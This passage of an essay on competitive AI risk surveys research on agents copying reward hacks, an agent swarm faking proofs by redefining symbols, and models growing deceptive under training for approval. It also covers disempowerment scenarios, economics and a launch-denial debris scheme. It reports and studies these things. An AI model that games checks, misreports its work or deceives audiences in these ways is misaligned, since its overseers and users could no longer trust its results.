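In the groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with the selfish instruction. Larger groups weaken the incentive to contribute to the common fund. The game doubles each contribution and divides it equally, so a player who puts in 1 point gets back half a point in a group of 4, but only 1/32 of a point in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues give another reason why size matters, which is that a small group will sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then do so well that others copy them. This almost never happens in a group of 64.

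This experiment comes closest to the worry about races, because nobody in the simulation wanted the poor result and nobody had to be especially selfish at the start. But Willis and colleagues' simulated users had no loyalty or switching costs and cared only about their scores, and the researchers present the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast. Tewolde and colleagues' contracts might well have prevented the poor result in the larger groups, although no one seems to have tried them at that size.

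### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

Competition can also change the models themselves. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, said which they preferred. The model then trained on the majority's favourite. In a second version, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

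El and Zou next had each trained model compete against its untrained version, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement. They used GPT-4o to look for false claims. In their summary, they sometimes pair a gain in one model with a rise in deception from another model or training method, so the table below matches each gain with the change in deception for the same model and method. Its figures come from the second version of the training.

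| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception rose in five cases out of six. In one, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though silicone wasn't in the product description. The largest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where the paper reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation, but more than 95% of the posts still passed the check. Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular, so deception is evidently not the only way to win.

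The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. False sales claims still rose, by 18% on average, but election disinformation showed no average change. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, though El and Zou did not run this test for elections or social media. Human audiences able to check the facts might also respond worse to false claims than GPT-4o mini did.

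The audience's approval is a partial objective because it rewards persuasion but not truth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests that training hard enough for approval would reduce truthfulness, and El and Zou found a small loss, roughly as expected. But they trained each model on the best of its own drafts, with no rival adapting in response, so the experiment is good evidence about training for approval and weaker evidence about competition. We don't know whether a long contest between firms would make the loss much larger.

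### How one accepted cheat spreads

A race also depends on how quickly one actor's winning method spreads to the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this among agents that were teammates rather than rivals. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The rules forbade tricks to pass the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent could cheat by, for example, writing a program that gave a wrong answer on the faulty test's input in order to pass it.

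Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record showing their teammates' work and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Other models reacted less strongly or not at all. One accepted cheat raised cheating from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9% to 86% in the much older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid adds that another team, using a different set-up, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI one, so ranking the companies on this would be rash. But at least one capable model did not copy the cheat, so the spread of cheating is not inevitable.

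To test why agents copy each other's cheating, Vaid showed them the same cheat under different labels. When agents read that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents seem to treat approval as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them how to get past the test.

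Warnings helped if they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one that the system had accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Three rounds after the first measurement, 30% of the remaining agents cheated in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% did where the honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

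Not all of the cheating spread from agent to agent. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, and in a separate test 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail but no one cheat. The study's headline total of 20,111 agents adds up sessions from 17 experiments and counts an agent again for each round it works, but no group had more than 256 members.

Similar things have happened without a planted cheater. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm of agents trying to prove mathematical theorems. One discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved claim became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

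In another recent incident, OpenAI agents used a message board to share ways to cheat. It is harder to say how much these agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that they would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Cheating may therefore have spread between agents less than it appears, because some of those who gathered on the board were already inclined to cheat.

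### From a simulated lake to a real race

These agents had no stable aims of their own for the experiments to reveal. In Rehm's harshest version of the lake, agents voted for their own expulsion 91% of the time after reading a sentence about their duty to the community, but only 2.5% of the time after reading one about self-interest. A state or company in a real race would have interests that a sentence could not change, as would an AI system with lasting goals, if developers build one. The choices of agents this suggestible are poor evidence about what such a system would do, though they suggest that whoever writes the instructions has great influence.

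The changes in behaviour were also mostly short-lived. In Vaid's study, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, it cheated in 39% of cases. In the large networks, every agent followed the rules on the second problem. The agents had no descendants, so a habit of cheating could not be inherited.

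Such habits could last if developers trained new models on work that a faulty check had accepted, which Vaid names as an open problem. They could also last if successful agents copied themselves, memories included, as in Bostrom's scenarios of copied minds. Neither happened in these experiments. El and Zou's training did alter the models permanently, but it was only a single pass through about a thousand examples per task.

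The comparison is more worrying on speed and numbers. Vaid's agents picked up a teammate's method from one round to the next, with no retraining, whereas farming took thousands of years to spread. Willis and colleagues found that outcomes got much worse as groups grew from 4 to 64 agents. An economy full of AI agents could involve millions of them, while Alanya had a few dozen boats.

The failure rates depend partly on how the researchers designed the games, so none of them is an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. If each of Rehm's five agents had needed 11 tons of fish per round instead of 7, they would have required 660 tons over 12 rounds, more than the largest possible catch of 650 tons. The success rate without laws would then have been zero instead of 52.5%, with the same models playing.

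## An automated economy that no longer depends on people

All of Rehm's simulated fishers needed fish, so each had some reason to keep the lake alive. Companies run by AI would not need food or drinking water, and if they came to dominate the economy, they might have no reason to preserve either. Two well-known scenarios describe how people could lose out to such an economy without a war or a coup. One is *gradual disempowerment*, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes it in detail. The other is Andrew Critch's "production web", in which automated companies trade mostly with one another until people can no longer survive.

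### How people could stop being needed

The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe starts with an ordinary business decision and does not assume that any AI system tries to seize power. Once AI does a job more cheaply than a person, a company that keeps paying people has higher costs than its rivals and loses customers to them. Even a manager who would rather keep the staff then has a strong reason to replace them. The same pressure later applies to decisions, because if a company requires a human signature on every contract, a rival without that requirement will close the deal first.

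Workers would lose influence as well as wages. A strike threatens only an employer who needs the strikers, and people with little income matter less as customers.

Governments would lose some of their practical reasons for listening to citizens. They now depend on taxes from people's work, and on officials, police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order. If most revenue came from AI companies, and machines did the administration and the fighting, governments could ignore the public much more easily, even if elections continued.

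*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to a *rentier state*, which lives on oil or another natural resource and so depends less on its people's labour. The comparison is useful, but the paper overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, but their citizens have little say in who governs them. Their example suggests that people could lose political power, or never gain it, while living comfortably. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

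Culture matters because people have to notice a problem before they can object to it. In the scenario, AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch, and whatever holds attention best spreads furthest, whether or not it is good for the audience. The same pressure appeared on a small scale in El and Zou's models, which mostly became a little less truthful when trained to please an audience.

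At present, people can often use one of these areas to correct a failure in another. For example, voters can make a government restrain companies, and journalists can expose a government that refuses. In the scenario, these corrections fail together. People without wages have less money for campaigns and newspapers. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies hesitates to restrain them, and voters who get their news from AI systems may not ask it to. The companies then automate further, which leaves everyone else with even less influence.

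### The production web

Critch's 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story with a worse ending. Companies buy software to advise their managers, then replace the managers with it, because companies that automate less fall behind. Automated firms in construction, property, materials and utilities begin to trade with one another. Robot factories join them, and eventually the whole group can run without outside input.

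People do very well at first. Goods are cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous payoffs. Regulators cannot follow the companies' transactions, and courts that judge monopolies by harm to consumers find no harm. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving them, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

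Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules relax them to avoid falling behind. In the fastest version, automated organisations start covering the Earth with factories in the second year. Critch argues that the ending stays the same because competition drives the process. If one company holds back, another can take over its part, so correcting a single company or AI system would not be enough.

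The stories assume that much of the economy adopts the most efficient method as soon as it exists. A commenter on the essay objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. Either could slow the process considerably but would not necessarily stop it.

Each group in the two scenarios pursues a partial objective that used to depend on people. The table shows where that dependence ends.

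| Group | Partial objective | Why it needed people | What ends the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Output or profit | Workers and customers | Machines do the work and other automated companies buy the output |
| Governments | Revenue and security | Taxpayers, officials and soldiers | AI companies pay the taxes and machines carry out orders |
| Media | Attention | Writers and audiences | AI does the writing, though the audience may still be human |

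A company told to raise output will look after its customers as long as it has to sell to them, even if its objective doesn't mention their survival. Once it can sell everything to other automated companies, it can raise output by using up the clean water people need, just as well-being is neglected in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website example. The effect on governments is less direct. A state that no longer needs its citizens has no particular reason to kill them, but it has less reason to stop a company from doing so.

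Still, the company will use up the water only if nobody who controls the company wants the water kept, and automation alone does not make that true.

### Losing work, losing control and losing influence

In both scenarios, human labour becomes uncompetitive, human owners lose control of what they own, and human values lose influence over what the economy does. Any of these could happen without the others. Pensioners live on savings and public money without selling any labour. Shareholders whose company is run by AI managers that ignore them might still have good jobs elsewhere. And owners in full control might give up every aim except growth because they feared falling behind, which would also be value erosion.

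None of the three is the same as extinction, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. It counts the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence. A country that automated its civil service, but whose citizens could still vote to reverse the decision, would not meet that condition.

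### Wages when machines can do every job

Economists have mostly studied the claim about labour. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power, or "compute". Compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing. In the long run, machines take over all the work that growth depends on, and a worker is worth the compute that would be needed to replace them. If all work is of this kind, output settles into a simple form:

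output = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the economy's compute, *H* is the compute it would take to reproduce everyone's work, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Labour's share of income is *H* / (*Q* + *H*), which falls towards zero as *Q* grows.

Workers' share of income can collapse even if their pay doesn't fall. Suppose there are 100 workers, one unit of compute can do the work of one worker, and each worker or unit produces $40,000 a year. With 100 units of compute, output is $8 million and workers receive half of it. With 9,900 units, output is $400 million and workers receive 1%, though each still earns $40,000.

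Restrepo estimates that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and one human brain the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have 80,000 to 8 million times the computers' total capacity. If hardware grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, computers would catch up in about 12 to 17 years. This is only a crude estimate, because the compute needed to do a person's job may differ greatly from what the brain uses, and hardware may not keep growing so fast.

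Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked exactly as people did before, they would produce as much as they used to. If they were earning less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, but a competitive market already maximises output. So they must earn at least as much as before. This applies to workers as a group, and individuals can still lose. When AI can do the last task that only a certain kind of worker could do, those workers lose the scarcity that kept their pay high.

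Restrepo acknowledges an important exception to the proof. The workers in the zone may need land or some other scarce resource, and they would have to compete with the AI economy for it. For example, suppose the 100 workers start without any compute, and two-thirds of output goes to wages and the other third to rent on a fixed amount of land. In the standard formula for such an economy, output grows with the two-thirds power of the work done. If the economy then adds 700 units of compute, each as productive as a worker, eight times as much work gets done on the same land.

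| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | $6 million | $24 million |
| Pay per worker | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Total wages | $4 million | $2 million |
| Rent on land | $2 million | $8 million |
| Income from compute | none | $14 million |

Pay halves although output has quadrupled. Restrepo points out that wages and rents together would still rise, as they do here, from $6 million to $10 million, and argues that people therefore can't become worse off collectively, because they own the land as well as their labour. That is true only while they own the land, and a worker who has none still loses half their pay. Restrepo's proof also leaves out resources that nobody owns, such as the atmosphere. A company that uses up the oxygen in the air pays no rent to anyone, and Critch's story ends with the loss of a resource of this kind.

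*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives a more general condition for when AI lowers wages, with ordinary capital such as buildings in place of land. The condition depends on *σ*, which measures how easily AI can replace labour. More AI lowers labour's share of income if *σ* is above 1, but it lowers wages only if *σ* is above 1/*α*, where *α* is the share of output that goes to ordinary capital. If that share is a third, more AI raises wages as long as *σ* is below 3. In the example with land, compute replaces workers perfectly, so *σ* is infinite and wages fall.

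Some economists doubt that labour will ever become so easy to replace. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies Restrepo's model by assuming that machines can never do some essential physical task. Labour then keeps a fixed share of income however much compute grows, at least if output depends on physical and mental work in the standard way. If physical work accounts for 20% of output, workers keep 20% of income. The disagreement is therefore about whether such a task exists. A task that is difficult for robots only for the next twenty years would only delay Restrepo's result.

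### Could owners and governments step in?

If wages fall, governments could make up the loss. In the example with land, a tax of about 9% on rent and income from compute would raise the $2 million that workers have lost. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the income from it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of such schemes, explains that the need for them could be great because everybody has one brain to earn with, while a small minority owns most capital and ownership of AI services is even more concentrated.

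Governments might no longer want to redistribute wealth once they stop needing their citizens, and this looks like a harder problem than paying for it. *Token Taxes* therefore argues for taxing AI use before governments reach that point. State allowances also don't restore the bargaining power people had as workers, because those who live on them can withhold their votes but not their labour.

Votes may be enough to keep people in control of an automated economy. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI agents act through companies with human owners, replies to Kulveit and colleagues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that owners would not willingly let an AI system spend their company's assets on its own goals. These are good reasons to expect people to resist losing control early on, while officials and soldiers are still human.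 They are weaker once AI systems fill those roles, because an election result has force only if whoever runs the government offices and the army obeys it.

Critics of the production web also ask how owners could lose control, and why an AI system that really worked for them would destroy the air they breathe. Critch answers that company boards would give up control bit by bit. Regular meetings with an AI chief executive would slow a company down, so its board would hold fewer of them, while wishing that other boards would stop cutting theirs. The critics reply that a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while heading towards everyone's death was never working for the board, and that preventing this is the central task of AI alignment research.

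The critics have the stronger argument, at least about extinction. An AI system that was honest with its owners would warn them and governments of the danger. A few large states control most of the world's AI industry, and they already regulate companies over dangers much smaller than human extinction, which would kill their own leaders too. Critch's story can happen only if the warnings fail or the states fail to agree. Either is possible, but competition between companies doesn't make either inevitable.

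Looking after people need not cost an owner much. Suppose that most owners reinvest 99% of their returns, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. If each owner's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of returns they reinvest, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the generous owner's share of it has shrunk by about a third, but that owner is nearly 7,000 times richer. Such a small disadvantage would take a very long time to matter, unless richer rivals could seize the owner's property. The strategy-stealing assumption concerns whether faithful AI would let good owners match their rivals in every other way.

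Human values could lose influence even if people kept their jobs and property. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. For example, a newspaper's reporters might work twice as fast because an AI assistant drafts their stories, while the paper's coverage slowly takes on the assistant's priorities. If slower papers closed, the news would change even though every reporter and owner was still human. Votes and redistribution wouldn't correct this, since voters might not notice the change. But this is much less clearly a catastrophe, and some such changes might be improvements.

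### Resistance, and how far the process has gone

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out the opposition the problem would provoke. People organise against technologies that threaten them, and countries adopt new technology at different speeds. Fear of what AI might do could cause an upheaval long before AI was capable of it, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička therefore expects many possible paths, including sudden reversals, rather than the scenario's single smooth decline.

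This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but it offers less reassurance, because opposition can fail or make things worse. Critch does include opponents in one version of the production web, but they act too late, when shutting the companies down would mean civil war with the companies and everyone who depends on them. Timing seems to matter more than whether people object at all, because strikes, tax revolts and mutinies work only while somebody still needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

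The available evidence suggests that the economy still depends on people. *Redistributive Policies*, published in September 2026, starts from an economy in which AI's effects are modest. Older data also count against the idea that automation must already be making workers poorer. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) find that the fall in labour's share of income accounted for 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. They estimate that further automation would raise wages in the United States and in the eleven other industrialised countries they studied.

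However, this need not continue in Autor and Kausik's model. For any given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at a particular labour share. Automation raises wages while labour's share is above that level and lowers them once it is below. Autor and Kausik place all twelve countries above it. Workers' pay could therefore rise for decades as the economy moved towards no longer needing them, which would give them little reason to object while objecting could still make a difference.

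## The race to be first to industrialise the solar system

Machines don't need air, food or mild weather, so an automated economy could keep growing in space after it ran short of room on Earth. The Sun emits about two billion times the power that reaches Earth, so collectors that caught a thousandth of its output would receive about two million times as much sunlight as Earth does. Writers usually imagine doing this with a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of solar panels in separate orbits around the Sun.

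### Why a head start could matter so much

Rockets could not carry that many panels up from Earth. In 2025 the world launched 3,194 tons of satellites on 321 rockets, according to *How Innovative Is China's Space Industry?* (2026), a report from the American think tank ITIF. A Dyson swarm would instead need *self-replicating* industry, meaning machines that mine asteroids or a planet for material to build copies of themselves.

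If 3,194 tons of such machinery could double its mass every month, it would weigh about as much as the planet Mercury after 57 doublings, which would take less than five years. If each doubling took five years, the same growth would take more than 280 years. Nobody has built a machine of this kind, and waste heat or a shortage of some rare material could slow its growth long before it reached that mass.

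Fast doubling also makes an early start valuable. If two rivals send identical machines a year apart, and both fleets double monthly, the earlier fleet is 4,096 times as large as the later one when the later one starts work. That ratio holds until the material runs out, by which time the first mover has nearly all of it. To match the first mover, the latecomer would have to launch 4,096 times as much machinery. If the fleets doubled every five years instead, a one-year head start would make the earlier fleet only about 15% larger.

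However, someone might gain control of Earth before a race in space begins, through better AI or faster-growing industry. If nobody did, one actor might still gain control of the solar system by building most of a Dyson swarm. The contest would move on to other stars only if nobody did that either. The importance of a race in space therefore depends partly on how likely someone is to win on Earth first.

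### How one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country could win on Earth without attacking anyone. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Countries have mostly grown exponentially in recent history, and if two of them grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more workers, which produce more output, so its growth rate rises as it gets bigger.

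The simplest equation for this is

d*X*/d*t* = *X*²

where *X* is the size of an economy and *t* is time. The growth rate is *X* itself, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. An economy that starts at *X*₀ reaches *X*₀ / (1 − *X*₀*t*) at time *t*. The table follows two economies that start at 0.6 and 0.4.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's share | Share under equal exponential growth |
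|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 69% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1 | 86% | 60% |
| 1.6 | 15 | 1.1 | 93% | 60% |

The follower grows too. By time 1.5 it is two and a half times its starting size, while the leader is ten times its own. If the leader's growth rate was 30% a year at the start, this takes about three years. Shortly afterwards, at time 1.67, the equation makes the leader infinitely large. No real economy could do that, so the equation can only describe a limited period before growth runs into physical limits. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

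The result also requires the two economies to interact little. If they trade freely, they grow more like a single economy, and there is no reason to expect the leader to pull away. Being the largest country is not enough either. A country with 40% of world output would lose to the others if they traded as one bloc, because the bloc would then be the economy that starts at 0.6. The United States has about a quarter of world output. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might plausibly take it past half, and points out that the United States and its allies together are already past half.

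No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would mean rebuilding supply chains for products such as computer chips, which currently depend on firms in many countries. Davidson replies that if this temporarily cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have its majority. With output doubling every year or faster, economies would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or get better terms by threatening to withdraw.

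Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that followers can copy. Discovering a technology is slow and expensive, while taking a robot apart to see how it works is much easier. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, who already have the factories and skilled workers, and the new robots would then multiply in Germany. A government could forbid such sales, but it would lose a lot of money and anger both its own companies and its allies. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

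On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that technology would spread much less once AI systems had replaced a company's staff, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could get a job there. This is a fair point about theft, but it does little to answer Davidson's point about trade, since a company that sells robots abroad gives foreign buyers access to them.

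### Would space add anything?

The growth model gives a reason for doubt, because its leader reaches 99% of total output after growing about 200-fold. Sunlight on Earth alone would allow energy production to grow about 10,000-fold. If growth produced further growth in this way and technology did not spread, one country could outgrow the others before anyone built much in space. If technology did spread, followers could probably copy space machinery as well.

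Davidson offers two answers. The more ambitious is that the first country into space might take more than its share. A country with 60% of world output might end up with over 90% of the solar system. Davidson isn't sure this would happen, because the other countries would see it coming and, with 40% of world output between them, might be able to claim 40% of the new resources.

The other answer doesn't depend on such an advantage. Suppose a country has 90% of world output only because its technology is ahead. When it runs out of things to discover, the others will catch up and its share will fall. But if it takes 90% of the solar system's energy and material before then, it keeps that share even after everyone has the same technology. Space would then matter because it would make a temporary lead permanent. This argument seems more convincing to me, though it assumes that property claims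 made during the rush would hold afterwards.

A country with a lead in rockets might also win this race without a lead on Earth. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in regular use, and whether this could make up for China growing faster on Earth. The first country to build industry in space would have more chances to learn from its mistakes, its choice of scarce orbital slots, and material it didn't have to launch from Earth. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking its equipment, or by attacking its launch sites.

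### Locking rivals out

A first mover could try to keep its lead by stopping anyone else from leaving Earth. Fin Moorhouse's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025) examines one method. An actor might first send out machines that can build an independent industry, then fill the orbits around Earth with debris so that nobody could follow.

At orbital speed, a fragment a few millimetres across can wreck a spacecraft. Moorhouse estimates the expected number of fatal collisions during a launch by multiplying the rate at which dangerous fragments cross each square metre by the rocket's area and the time it spends among them. At present, roughly 10⁻¹¹ dangerous fragments cross a square metre each second. A rocket with an area of 100 square metres takes about 500 seconds to pass through them, which gives one fatal collision for every two million launches. A satellite is in much more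 danger because it stays among the fragments for years.

Debris can multiply by itself because each collision produces fragments that can cause more collisions. Moorhouse thinks this process, called *Kessler syndrome*, is more likely than not within ten years of an industrial explosion if operators keep ignoring disposal rules and nobody develops much better ways to avoid or remove debris. In a pessimistic case, launches would become 500,000 times more dangerous than today. A rocket would then face 0.25 expected collisions and get through 78% of the time, so reaching outer space would require only about 28% more launches. The greater harm would be to satellites, including those that countries use to check arms control agreements and watch for nuclear attack.

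Deliberate debris could be much worse. An attacker could launch it as millimetre-sized grains, the most dangerous size for its weight. By Moorhouse's formula, 59,000 tons of grains would cause an average of ten collisions per rocket launch. (The published note gives 6,000 tons, apparently because of a slip in converting kilograms to tons.) Only about one rocket in 22,000 would get through. Launching the grains would cost around $60 billion at $1,000 per kilogram, or perhaps $1.2 billion after 15 years if launch prices kept falling by 23% a year.

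That is within a large country's budget, but about 18 times the weight of all the satellites launched in 2025. Other countries would surely notice and could destroy the launch sites. Moorhouse assumes that every grain is fatal, but expects the real requirement to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times greater. Shielding would raise it further, since a thin sheet of metal breaks a fast grain into a spray that a second layer can absorb. The International Space Station has survived for decades with shields of this type.

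Launching the debris from the Moon would take less energy and be harder for rivals to prevent. But loose material thrown from the Moon does not settle into low Earth orbit unless it is slowed down. Using the atmosphere to slow it could take three to six months, during which most of the grains would drift away or burn up. Steerable spacecraft could deliver the grains, but that would lose much of the advantage of using the Moon.

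A more basic problem with the plan is that an actor strong enough to hold off every other country during months of launches could probably dominate Earth directly, without the debris. Moorhouse wrote in comments beneath *Could space debris block access to outer space* that debris had turned out to be much less important for the long-term future than it had first seemed, although there might be better ways to block launches. Inspecting large payloads would still be an easy precaution, because thousands of tons of sand are hard to disguise.

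### Who owns an asteroid?

The main law governing activity in space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which every major space power has joined. It forbids countries to claim sovereignty over the Moon, the planets or any other part of space by occupation, use or any other means. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on celestial bodies, and guarantees all countries free access to those bodies. Governments are responsible for what their companies do in space, so a country can't get round the treaty by having a company claim territory for it.

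The treaty does not mention mining, and lawyers disagree about whether it allows it. Some argue that taking minerals is appropriation, which the treaty forbids. Others compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch. The United States adopted the second view in a 2015 law that lets its citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids and other bodies. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, also treat extraction as compatible with the treaty. More than 50 countries have signed them, but China and Russia have not.

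The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have put mining under an international system, but few countries joined, and none of the leading space powers did. In 2026 a company can therefore own asteroid ore under American law, while no widely accepted treaty sets how much anyone may take or who should share the proceeds. A United Nations working group has until 2027 to finish drafting principles on space resources. Moorhouse (2022), in *Space governance*, warned that regulation was falling behind private interest in space, and that the world might settle some of these questions too early.

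The ban on territorial claims would do little to stop a determined first mover. A country could build most of a Dyson swarm without claiming any territory, since it would own its panels just as it owns its satellites. Panels closer to the Sun could shade a rival's panels further out. Sealing off Earth with debris would be much harder to reconcile with the guarantee of free access, but the treaty has no court or police force of its own to prevent it.

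### What hurrying costs

If being first is worth so much, competitors have a reason to skip precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. They had AI in mind, but say the model also applies to other technologies that give a large advantage to whoever succeeds first. Self-replicating machines seem to be one such technology.

In the model, *n* teams compete to finish first. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams,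 so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But one time in *n* it would have won anyway, and it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

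*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. A large *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners, which makes teams more careful. More rivals or greater enmity make them less careful.

The table gives the probability of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
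|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity would cut the 60% risk to 20%. But adding teams does not always increase the risk. If *μ* is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

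Surprisingly, information about where teams stand can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to hurry. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar effect in human players, who acted less safely when they were losing. Their game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so they never knew how long they had to catch up.

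But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and can't react to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms keep advancing a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. Neither goes beyond a certain point if they see each other's decisions immediately, but if they find out too slowly, both may race on until disaster is certain. Finding out faster doesn't always help, because it can also tempt a firm to wait for the other to stop first.

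Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a compatible result for firms that can pause and restart. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for both to hold back. Together, these models suggest that knowing whether a rival is keeping to a slower pace helps, but learning how strong the rival is before making an irreversible choice can hurt. In a real race, an inspector checking a rival's pace would often learn its strength too.

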